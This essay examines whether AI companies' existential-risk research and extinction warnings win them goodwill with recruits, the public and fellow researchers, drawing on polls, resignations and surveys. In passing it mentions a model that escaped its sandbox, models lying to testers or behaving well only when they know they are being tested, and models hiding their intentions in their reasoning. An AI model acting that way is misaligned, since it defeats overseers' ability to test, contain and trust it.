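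Departures are equally hard to interpret. Thinking Machines, the start-up Weng helped found, lost four co-founders within a year, and Google lost Jumper and another of its best-known researchers in quick succession. One researcher at a frontier company has pointed out that few people in the industry stay anywhere for long, and that turnover at OpenAI was high among all staff, including those who didn't work on safety. To show that x-risk research helps it keep people, a company would have to show that it loses fewer of them than its rivals do, after allowing for pay. The best evidence would be its own records of who rejected an offer and why.

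### The complaint about idealistic recruits

Some people in the safety movement agree that x-risk research attracts talented people, and object to it for that reason. The critic who complained to 80,000 Hours feared that companies would use alignment work to appear safety-conscious, fend off stricter rules, and attract idealistic engineers who would then help make the models more powerful. On this view, sincere alignment researchers do harm if they do good work and let the company publicize it.

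A harsher version of the complaint is that the companies fund safety research teams, write principles and hire well-meaning people, but drop any of this that threatens to slow them down. The complaint can hold even if the employees and the chief executive are entirely sincere, because it is about what the companies do when safety and progress conflict. Critics think they choose progress nearly every time.

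A researcher at one of the companies has replied that both sides gain from the relationship, because companies mind delaying a release much more than giving up computing power. A safety team can therefore ask for about 5% of a company's computers, an enormous amount by academic standards, and meet little resistance. If the company gets some good publicity in return, the researcher thinks the useful research is worth it. The same researcher repeated the point of the January 2025 comment, that a company could get better publicity for its money elsewhere, and jokingly gave curing cancer in puppies as an example.

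Other defenders think it helps to have people who worry about existential risk inside the company, because they can see what it is building, talk to the engineers over lunch, and report serious misconduct. The critic gave little weight to the chance to report misconduct, arguing that safety staff protect nobody if they keep waiting for a better moment to speak out.

The point about delays is a good one, but it helps the critics as much as the defenders. If setting aside 5% of its computers costs the company little, then a safety team is a weak costly signal, and a postponed release is a stronger one. By that standard, the four-month delay to Mythos is a stronger signal than a long list of papers, unless Anthropic had a commercial reason to wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the company, grants in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it sometimes does things he appreciates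 "at substantial cost", but he still considers its safety culture inadequate.

Whether the research is worth the publicity it gives the company depends mostly on whether it reduces the risk. A few more job applicants for the company are a minor drawback if the research makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely. If it achieves nothing, the only benefit is to the company's reputation.

### How a company loses this goodwill

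A company can spend money on x-risk research and end up with less goodwill than before, as OpenAI did. Its promise to give the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power impressed people who worried about x-risk, and they were the ones who noticed when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had already left. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

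Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was fit to publish. If he was right, the people who promoted the company's research were also shaping it. Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) presented his resignation as one more in a series. His team, which worked on how ready the world was for highly capable AI, closed when he left.

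OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left later in the year. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team. The company said the researchers leading work on each danger all reported to its new head of safety. That may well be a sensible arrangement, but after so many reorganisations, outsiders who had followed the story had little reason to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

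In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

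OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't explain in detail what the three had done, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company has to protect some secrets, and a researcher may break a reasonable rule for a good cause. But whoever is right, the suspicion that doing the job well might look like disloyalty can put off a prospective recruit. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

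The calculation should include the chance of such a loss. Suppose the invented team gains the company 20 points with recruits, but there is one chance in four that the company will later close it in a way that leaves the company 40 points down. The expected gain is then 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40, or 5 points, and a point of recruits' favour has to be worth 5.8 before the team is a better investment than the child-safety feature. A company that isn't sure it will keep its promises to x-risk researchers would do better not to make them. Closing a child-safety project would also cause a scandal, but such a project is less likely to delay or block the company's next model.

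Anthropic is losing some of this audience even though it has kept its x-risk research. On the day its shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company that September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it was still true to its original vision. It hired Karpathy and Jumper in the months before this dispute peaked, so their arrival can't show whether the dispute will drive recruits away. Its critics object to the models it is building, not to how little x-risk research it does, so more research of the same kind is unlikely to win them back.

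## Are companies that warn of extinction believed?

Many of the critics who protest against Anthropic think the danger is real and the company is making it worse. Other critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. If they are right, the January 2025 comment was wrong in a way that neither commenter considered, because companies can talk about extinction in interviews for free, even if x-risk research is an expensive way to win goodwill.

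### The charge

The most familiar criticism of these warnings is that they advertise the product. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that anything able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He wrote in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering going public, and he argues that companies valued so highly need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history.

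This explanation fits investors better than customers. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) said the warnings helped companies raise money but frightened consumers. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, while an NBC News poll found that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The fundraising doesn't prove that the warnings helped, since investors could also see that Anthropic's products were selling well. By September, before the latest warnings from Anthropic's staff, the companies were in "full panic" about the public's dislike of AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

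Serazio's own research also suggests that fear doesn't sell chatbots. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies would presumably have mentioned extinction in their commercials if it appealed to customers.

Another version of the charge is that lawmakers who think only a few careful companies can be trusted with AI may write rules that start-ups can't afford to follow. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, expects doomsday stories to scare lawmakers into passing terrible laws that rich men have written for themselves. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors. R Street casts AI safety advocates as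 the Baptists. The theory can hold even if the advocates are honest and don't know whom they are helping.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, points out that an industry can also use the charge of regulatory capture to defeat rules it dislikes, and that this works best on people who already distrust corporations. Reading the proposed rule is therefore more useful than guessing at its supporters' motives. For example, a licence that costs every developer $10 million would favour large companies, but a testing requirement that applies only to the largest developers would not.

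The most serious version of the charge is that talk of extinction lets companies escape responsibility for harm they already do. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies agreed to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks AI executives have found a better strategy, which is to draw attention to possible future harms instead of casting doubt on documented ones. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which has had real catastrophes, always played down the risk.

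Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Neither the American government, writing about AI's risks in 2016, nor the European Commission, doing so in 2021, mentioned the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European law then under negotiation.

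This sequence fits the charge, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could also explain it. The final AI Act imposed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done. Kayser-Bril attributes the Center for AI Safety's statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were only two of its signatories.

Kayser-Bril also disagrees with the January 2025 comment about what people find relatable. He suspects that politicians and journalists took up existential risk because they found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. Both views could be right, since none of the message tests included ministers or newspaper editors. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar complaint to the BBC, saying that the companies tell people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited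 workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Experiments on ordinary readers have found little sign of such distraction, but Kayser-Bril's argument is about lawmakers.

### Insincere, convenient or false

These critics often treat three claims as one: that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, that the warnings help the companies, and that the warnings are false. Someone who sells smoke alarms profits from warning people about house fires, but the danger is real and he may believe in it.

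By autumn 2026, few prominent critics were arguing that the companies' warnings were insincere. Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, calls the warnings "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. Yet he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon, or of Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the technology industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it.

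Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks that the young researchers who spoke out were "spooked by their own card tricks", but that Musk and Sam Altman took advantage of the fear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, also distinguishes whether insiders believe the warnings from whether the warnings are true. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 but credits Coxon with revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

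None of this settles whether the warnings are true, and people have to study the technology to find out. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a question-and-answer page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an executive may exploit talk of danger and still be building something dangerous. Ball objects to trusting companies just because they make the technology, but that is no better a reason to dismiss them.

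On the technology itself, Seymour thinks a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers describe a model as having a goal because the description helps predict what it will do. In his view, they then treat this goal as a real cause that could give the model other goals, such as staying switched on. He may be right about what happens inside the model, but the danger depends on what it does, just as a heat-seeking missile endangers a pilot without having an inner life.

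### What an insincere company would not copy

Replies to the charge that companies warn of extinction for profit mostly argue that the companies are sincere, so their strength depends on how hard the evidence would be to fake. One reply is that if talk of extinction were good for business, every AI company would do it. The heads of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the risk or said little about it. A researcher at a frontier company has joked that, if the warnings are lies told for profit, Meta must be unusually honest. The same researcher says that the companies that talk most about catastrophe also hire the most safety researchers and are the most willing to support laws that the rest of the industry opposes.

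Meta's silence about extinction risk is good evidence that warnings don't help every AI company. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, a position that is valuable partly because few rivals take it. The hiring is also inconclusive, since it may attract enough recruits to be worthwhile.

A long record of concern about AI risk is harder to fake. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei and others debated how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Amodei did not yet work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money.

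Amodei expressed his fear in 2013, years before he founded Anthropic, so he can't have invented it to promote the company. He is therefore unlikely to be outright insincere, though he could since have persuaded himself that whatever suits Anthropic also makes the world safer. We can't infer anything about other executives from his record. Some readers of these arguments accept that Altman was worried in 2015 but suspect that he emphasised the danger while doing so attracted money and staff, then played it down when it no longer did.

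The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in his newsletter, Obsolete, that executives similarly talk less about x-risk as their companies grow. This counts against the simplest form of the charge that the warnings are advertising, because a larger company needs more money and should therefore advertise more. But in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public. The warnings may have returned because there was stock to sell or because the danger was closer, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

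People who resign to repeat the warning do so at their own expense. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander adds that Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. The amount is uncertain because Coxon had been there only a few months. Bode uses that short stay to dismiss Coxon as inexperienced, but Marcus notes that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

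These resignations are strong evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence about their employers, since executives can be cynical even when their staff are not. The resignations do make a coordinated publicity campaign hard to believe, because a company running one would be unlikely to want a researcher to quit and accuse it on television of gambling with people's lives. If executives are faking concern, the more plausible audience is their own staff, whose fear is real.

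Researchers outside the companies have less to gain. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, by Grace and colleagues. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He concludes that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies. That overstates the evidence, because the figures he quotes don't compare the two groups, but they do show that the worry is common among people with no shares to sell. Yann LeCun, a famous sceptic who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, says he isn't worried, but he also has a commercial interest, because he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

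Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos in April 2026 is ambiguous evidence of sincerity. The delay must have cost the company sales, but Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes as an example of marketing through fear. Announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is good publicity for it, so the delay shows sincerity only if it cost Anthropic more than the publicity was worth. A company gives better evidence when its reason for waiting is embarrassing, for example that the model lied to its testers.

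A company risks little by calling for everyone to slow down if it expects nobody to agree, as the moratorium proposed in 2023 illustrates. Advance promises about safety commit it to more, but it can rewrite them. A cynical company would be much less willing to accept a law that lets an outside body block its next release, because it would lose control of its launch dates and could not quietly change its mind. Support for a particular law of that kind, while it still has a chance of passing, would therefore be better evidence that a company believes its own warnings than any number of further warnings.

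### Why people believe the warning and distrust the speaker

In the Politico poll of 13–15 September 2026, about half of the Americans surveyed said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, The Express Tribune reported, and 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. So only a minority saw the warnings as marketing, even during a week of alarming headlines. The 26% may understate suspicion, though, because someone who suspected the companies of wanting favourable laws might have answered differently.

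Many people believed the warnings, but few trusted the leaders of AI companies who gave them. At the end of that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. If about half of Americans think the leaders mean what they say and only 24% trust them, at least a quarter must think they are sincere without trusting them. This estimate is rough because it combines two polls.

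People can believe a company's warning without trusting the company to keep them safe. If the head of an airline said that his planes might crash, passengers would tend to believe him, because he has every reason to say the opposite, but they would book with another airline. Many people who distrust AI leaders may feel the same way. In Seismic's June 2025 survey, more people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind than thought they did.

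Focus groups provide some support for this explanation. Engagious also tested an optimistic script in summer 2026, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. They rejected the idea that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. People expect a company with something to sell to promise better health, so they discount the promise. Participants found executives' warnings a little more believable, at least if they were liberals.

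People may also believe in the danger without taking an executive's word for it. After hearing how OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Someone who already thinks machines might turn on people can agree with Amodei without giving him credit for the warning.

People who believe a warning but distrust the person who gives it want someone else in charge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Some of Engagious's liberal participants doubted that even regulation would work, expecting companies to flout it or the government to enforce it badly.

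A company that wants goodwill gains little from being believed when it warns of extinction, and if the warnings were meant to win over the public, they have gone badly. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* describes AI companies spending heavily on lobbying to win people over after years of telling them that AI could be catastrophic. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power and is not neutral, but the Axios reports of anxious executives are consistent with its account.

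### Warning while building

Much of the distrust comes from the obvious question of why companies that think AI could kill everyone are building it. The headline of a Current Affairs article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, sums up what many people feel.

Companies that warn of extinction while building AI argue that somebody will build it anyway. If, hypothetically, a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it competes and 25% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals, competing is the safer choice, though a 20% chance of disaster is still appalling. A company can therefore warn about AI and build it without being hypocritical. Seymour describes the same reasoning when he says that these companies use the risk to justify their work.

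Every company can make this calculation with itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. A company that joins the race may also make its rivals hurry, in which case the risk would have been lower without it. Nobody can check the 25% figure, and it is convenient to believe for anyone who wants to build the technology anyway. The answer shows that a company can warn about the technology and build it without contradicting itself, but it isn't evidence of sincerity, because a cynic could give the same answer.

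David Krueger, an AI researcher who worked on these risks before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, gave a more sympathetic account to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said it was "demonstrably false" that the warnings were a publicity stunt, though executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. In his view, the executives are desperate. He said they think they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they would like someone to defuse the race but don't generally believe anyone can.

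Even people who share AI executives' fears of extinction may wish the executives would stop voicing them. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, a LessWrong post by Less_raichu, argues that the two men are "poisoning the well". According to the post, most people hear about existential risk from executives who conspicuously don't say "shut it down". An ordinary listener thinks that if AI might kill everyone, its development should obviously stop, and that anyone who accepts the danger but doesn't want to stop is probably lying. The listener then distrusts other people who warn of extinction, and grows more suspicious if they hesitate to support a ban on new data centres.

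On the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters have compared OpenAI with ExxonMobil. One, replying to Akash in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, thinks AI companies should not have a significant voice in the movement's discussions of AI, because they exist mainly to make money. The comparison also shows why campaigners might want these companies to keep such a voice. An oil company's admission that its product warms the planet is useful because it comes from an oil company.

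A commenter on LessWrong told a campaigner who had criticised AI companies that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made campaigners' work far easier by acknowledging the risk of extinction, and that campaigners quote them constantly. The commenter asked what would have happened if the leading companies had been Meta and Nvidia, and their executives had called the risk science fiction. Campaigners would presumably have found it much harder to get people to listen.

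Others answered Less_raichu. One had never heard anyone in AI safety say that OpenAI and Anthropic should be "supercharged". Another listed positions between cheering for the companies and banning data centres, and said that someone can reject a ban without wanting the companies to go faster. A third said that some people seem lukewarm about data-centre bans because they think such bans do too little. That position is reasonable, but people who expect a yes or a no will easily mistake it for opposition.

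The polls support Less_raichu only in part. People mostly don't trust the executives, but about half think they mean what they say, so their warnings still have some credibility. The public doesn't insist on a shutdown either. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. An executive who calls for a slowdown is therefore asking for something close to what most people want, but would be more convincing if their own company slowed first.

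The argument is stronger for conservatives, who were unmoved when Engagious cited Musk, Altman and Amodei. But those focus groups didn't hear the same warning from anyone else, so they can't show whether citing the executives did harm or had no effect. An experiment could attribute the same warning to an executive, an academic and an employee who had resigned, and show each version to a different group. Until someone runs it, campaigners have little reason to rely on executives when they can quote Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, or describe the escaped model without asking anyone to trust a company.

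## What does working on x-risk do to a researcher's reputation?

A researcher's career depends little on the public's opinion of AI executives and much more on the opinions of other researchers, who review each other's papers, award grants and university posts, and choose whom to cite and work with. The January 2025 commenter called x-risk "weird and unrelatable" to reassure people who feared serving as publicity. But if colleagues also find the subject weird, studying it may hurt researchers' reputations.

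### What a researcher can lose

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, where a few anonymous reviewers judge each paper. Accepted papers and the citations they bring help researchers get jobs and grants. A paper usually opens by explaining why its problem matters. If the explanation is that a future AI system might deceive its makers and seize control, a reviewer who finds this absurd may trust the rest of the paper less, even if the experiments are sound. The reviewer may also fairly object that experiments on today's models are weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

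*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of sceptics' objections, includes several reasons for keeping quiet about the danger. Some people feared that discussing it would bring regulation and scare off funders, causing another "AI winter", a period when money for AI dries up. Others worried about the whole field's reputation. Sensational press coverage had probably also given many researchers "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of AI risk reminded them of Hollywood. And some critics said that many leading safety researchers didn't write code and so weren't qualified to judge. The catalogue shows that these attitudes existed, but not how common they were or whether anyone lost a job because of them.

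Any harm to a researcher's reputation is probably smaller if the researcher is already famous. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel prize to support his reputation when he calls AI an existential threat, while a doctoral student who does the same has only a few papers to be judged on.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Researchers who worried about x-risk could reduce this damage to their reputations by choosing a less alarming name for their subject. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, called it "Friendly AI". A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men worked, has since explained that the institute dropped the name because "friendly" suggested that the whole problem was to give a machine kind values, whereas MIRI also meant the engineering needed to direct and control it. MIRI wanted a more neutral-sounding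 word, and coordinated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "alignment".

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, dates the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. Its first users were thinking about highly advanced future systems. By 2022, OpenAI was using "aligned" in a paper about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, where misalignment meant that language models could be untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful. Researchers could now work on alignment without anyone assuming they were interested in extinction risk, but the drawback was that people could no longer tell from the word which researchers were.

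Andrew Critch and David Krueger put their motive in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, and they suggested several reasons. Computer scientists weren't used to writing about the harm their inventions might do. Work relevant to human survival was usually relevant to smaller problems too, so researchers tended to explain it by those more concrete uses. The idea had also first become popular as science fiction, which put some academics off.

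Critch and Krueger proposed to get past the science fiction by being more careful and analytical. They focused on extinction rather than a vaguer "catastrophe" partly because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees it would be bad. They examined 29 research directions, such as making AI systems easier to understand and teaching them people's preferences, and explained how each might help humanity survive or make things worse. Many researchers would pursue these directions anyway for unrelated reasons, so someone could take up the agenda without leaving ordinary machine learning.

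Critch later said he had avoided the term "AI safety" because he saw it as a way to neither confirm nor deny what the work was about. He also thought x-risk was too close for researchers to keep treating it as a problem for later.

### Christiano and Casper

A neutral name can also gain a bad reputation from other people's work. In 2022 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, worried that companies were using alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people who found these systems frustrating would turn against alignment itself. He worked on alignment mainly because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%. He saw alignment as a way to give developers control over what a system does. He considered whether it should write erotica or discuss politics a separate question for developers, customers and legislators, a distinction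 that annoyed users were unlikely to make.

One reader thought the backlash had begun. Stability AI had removed sexual images from its image generator's training data, and the new version seemed worse at drawing people. The reader knew of someone who had bought an expensive computer just to retrain the model. Another reader asked whether anyone still cared about x-risk, or whether alignment was now about stopping ChatGPT from opposing abortion. These are anecdotes from one discussion, and nobody seems to have measured whether frustrated users blame alignment research or just the company.

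Stephen Casper, who studies the inner workings of AI models, accepted Christiano's worry but objected to any suggestion that x-risk work is separate from near-term uses. He argued that harms such as discrimination and unemployment matter in themselves, and that dealing with them teaches useful lessons. Engineers who make self-driving cars reliable have to learn to detect when a system is in an unfamiliar situation. Laws against discriminatory AI create procedures that could later delay a dangerous system.

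His third argument, about reputation, was that the x-risk community made unnecessary critics by dismissing people who worked on present harms. Several sympathetic outsiders had told him that this made them reluctant to get involved. He called it "overwhelmingly clear" that this dismissiveness caused more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did, but a few months of conversations is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

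Christiano agreed that some near-term uses were worth working on, and that helping the people who cared about them was a good way to learn and make friends. But he didn't want to mislead anyone about his own priorities. He was developing a method to detect when an AI system behaves normally for abnormal reasons, for example because it knows someone is testing it. If people thought the method was for preventing car crashes, many of his technical choices would look very strange, and he would push his research in the wrong direction if he tried to satisfy a reviewer who believed this. Others might like the work for reasons he would feel "kind of dishonest" about encouraging.

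Casper replied that any misaligned system has a bug, meaning some situation in which it does something bad, and that he couldn't think of a tool that would find hidden misalignment but no other bugs. Another participant suggested a lie detector for AI systems, which wouldn't help with a self-driving car that crashes, because the car isn't lying. Casper thought the underlying method might still be useful elsewhere.

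Whether a near-term justification is honest therefore depends partly on the technology. A researcher whose tool makes cars safer can honestly say so, but one who expects it to be useless for cars, and mentions them only to please a reviewer, is misdescribing the work to gain respectability.

Jha and colleagues show why the different meanings of "alignment" can't always share a name comfortably. They distinguish three:

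- task reliability, where an AI system does what its developers want;
- social judiciousness, where it doesn't cause or worsen harmful trends in society;
- takeover avoidance, where a very capable AI doesn't pursue goals that are bad for people.

Progress on one problem can make another worse. A model that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but if it secretly had its own aims, its accuracy might help it deceive people. Training a model to keep offensive thoughts out of its written reasoning makes it more pleasant to use, but may teach it to hide its intentions.

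Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences create separate submission tracks and reviewer pools for the different kinds of alignment. This would protect an x-risk paper from a reviewer who thinks its premise is nonsense. It might also make acceptance less impressive to sceptics, because the reviewers would already be worried about takeovers. Jha and colleagues also point out that speculation is a matter of degree, since predicting how a chatbot will affect society requires some too.

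### What AI researchers think of the risk

In 2016, 48% of machine-learning researchers who answered a survey by AI Impacts wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more. AI Impacts invited authors from a wider range of conferences in later years, which could explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

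Critics have attacked these surveys for asking about extinction at all. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, said it emphasised "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen. Others suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median estimate was 5% even among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the suspicion of bias, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people without a settled view, so they may be weak evidence of how those people treat colleagues.

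A University College London survey seems to have found something different. Its researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Only about 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a page that appears to date from October 2025. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

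But the answers were so varied that no subject got a large share. Bias, which has its own conferences, got 4.5%, and privacy got 4.0%. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, which many people would group with existential risk. The two surveys are also compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud. AI Impacts, which is hardly neutral here, adds that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey.

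Neither survey measured what researchers think of people who work on x-risk, though Field's, published in February 2025, comes closer. In it, 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought this and still agreed that researchers should be concerned. Those people might think an x-risk researcher exaggerates and still respect the work.

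The averages by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), suggest that companies and universities don't differ much.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

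In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more sceptical of the risk than academics but slightly more favourable towards safety work. With fewer than 20 people from industry in the sample, both differences could easily be chance. The much larger London survey found that about the same share of people in companies and universities named existential risk. People who thought safety research silly may also have been less likely to answer Field's survey.

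How researchers present existential risk may affect their reputation as much as the subject itself. Field describes Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts, who preferred material on AI risk that was written by other machine-learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical. If that still holds, a paper measuring deception in a current model should help its author's reputation more than an essay about superintelligence, even if the same fear motivates both.

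### Is there still a penalty?

X-risk researchers can get published. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identifies 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords, which include deceptive AI and existential risk, and 2,959 used only ethics keywords, which cover present harms such as bias. The other 609 used keywords from both lists.

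If reviewers were rejecting everything associated with x-risk, safety papers probably wouldn't have kept level with ethics papers. But the safety papers include work on making systems robust, which many researchers do without thinking about extinction. The figures also don't show what reviewers rejected, or how many authors left their real motive out of the introduction. ICML accepted a paper that discusses AI takeover by name, so the words alone are not enough to get a paper rejected, though that paper was about definitions and reviewers didn't have to believe a takeover was likely to accept it.

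Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics. They call the two fields silos, but their own figures suggest the fields are less separate than that, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. People also tend to write papers with colleagues they already know, so the division isn't evidence that either side looks down on the other. Jha and colleagues cite this study in support of separate reviewer pools and describe it as an analysis of citations, but it counted co-authors, so it can't show how reviewers treat papers from the other side.

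The evidence on jobs and grants is thinner still. At some companies, work on x-risk has clearly gone from a stigma to an advantage, as Anthropic's early recruitment from the safety community shows. Competition for jobs on safety teams also suggests that plenty of people think the work is good for their careers, or worth doing even if it hurts them. No comparable evidence exists for universities. A hiring committee might value an x-risk researcher for attracting students and donations, or dismiss the research as science fiction, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of how such candidates fare.

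An experiment could at least measure the penalty in peer review. Researchers could write two introductions for each of a set of real papers, one about losing control of advanced AI and one about making current products reliable, and assign the versions to reviewers at random. Any difference in scores would come from the stated motive, since the rest of each paper would be identical.

### Respect inside x-risk circles

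Among people who worry about x-risk, researchers can face the opposite pressure. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the upcoming Summit on Existential Security were surveyed, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. A researcher who put the chance at 5% would be typical of the authors AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 but unusually unworried at that summit. Someone who spends their career on bias in hiring tools might feel out of place there for the same reason.

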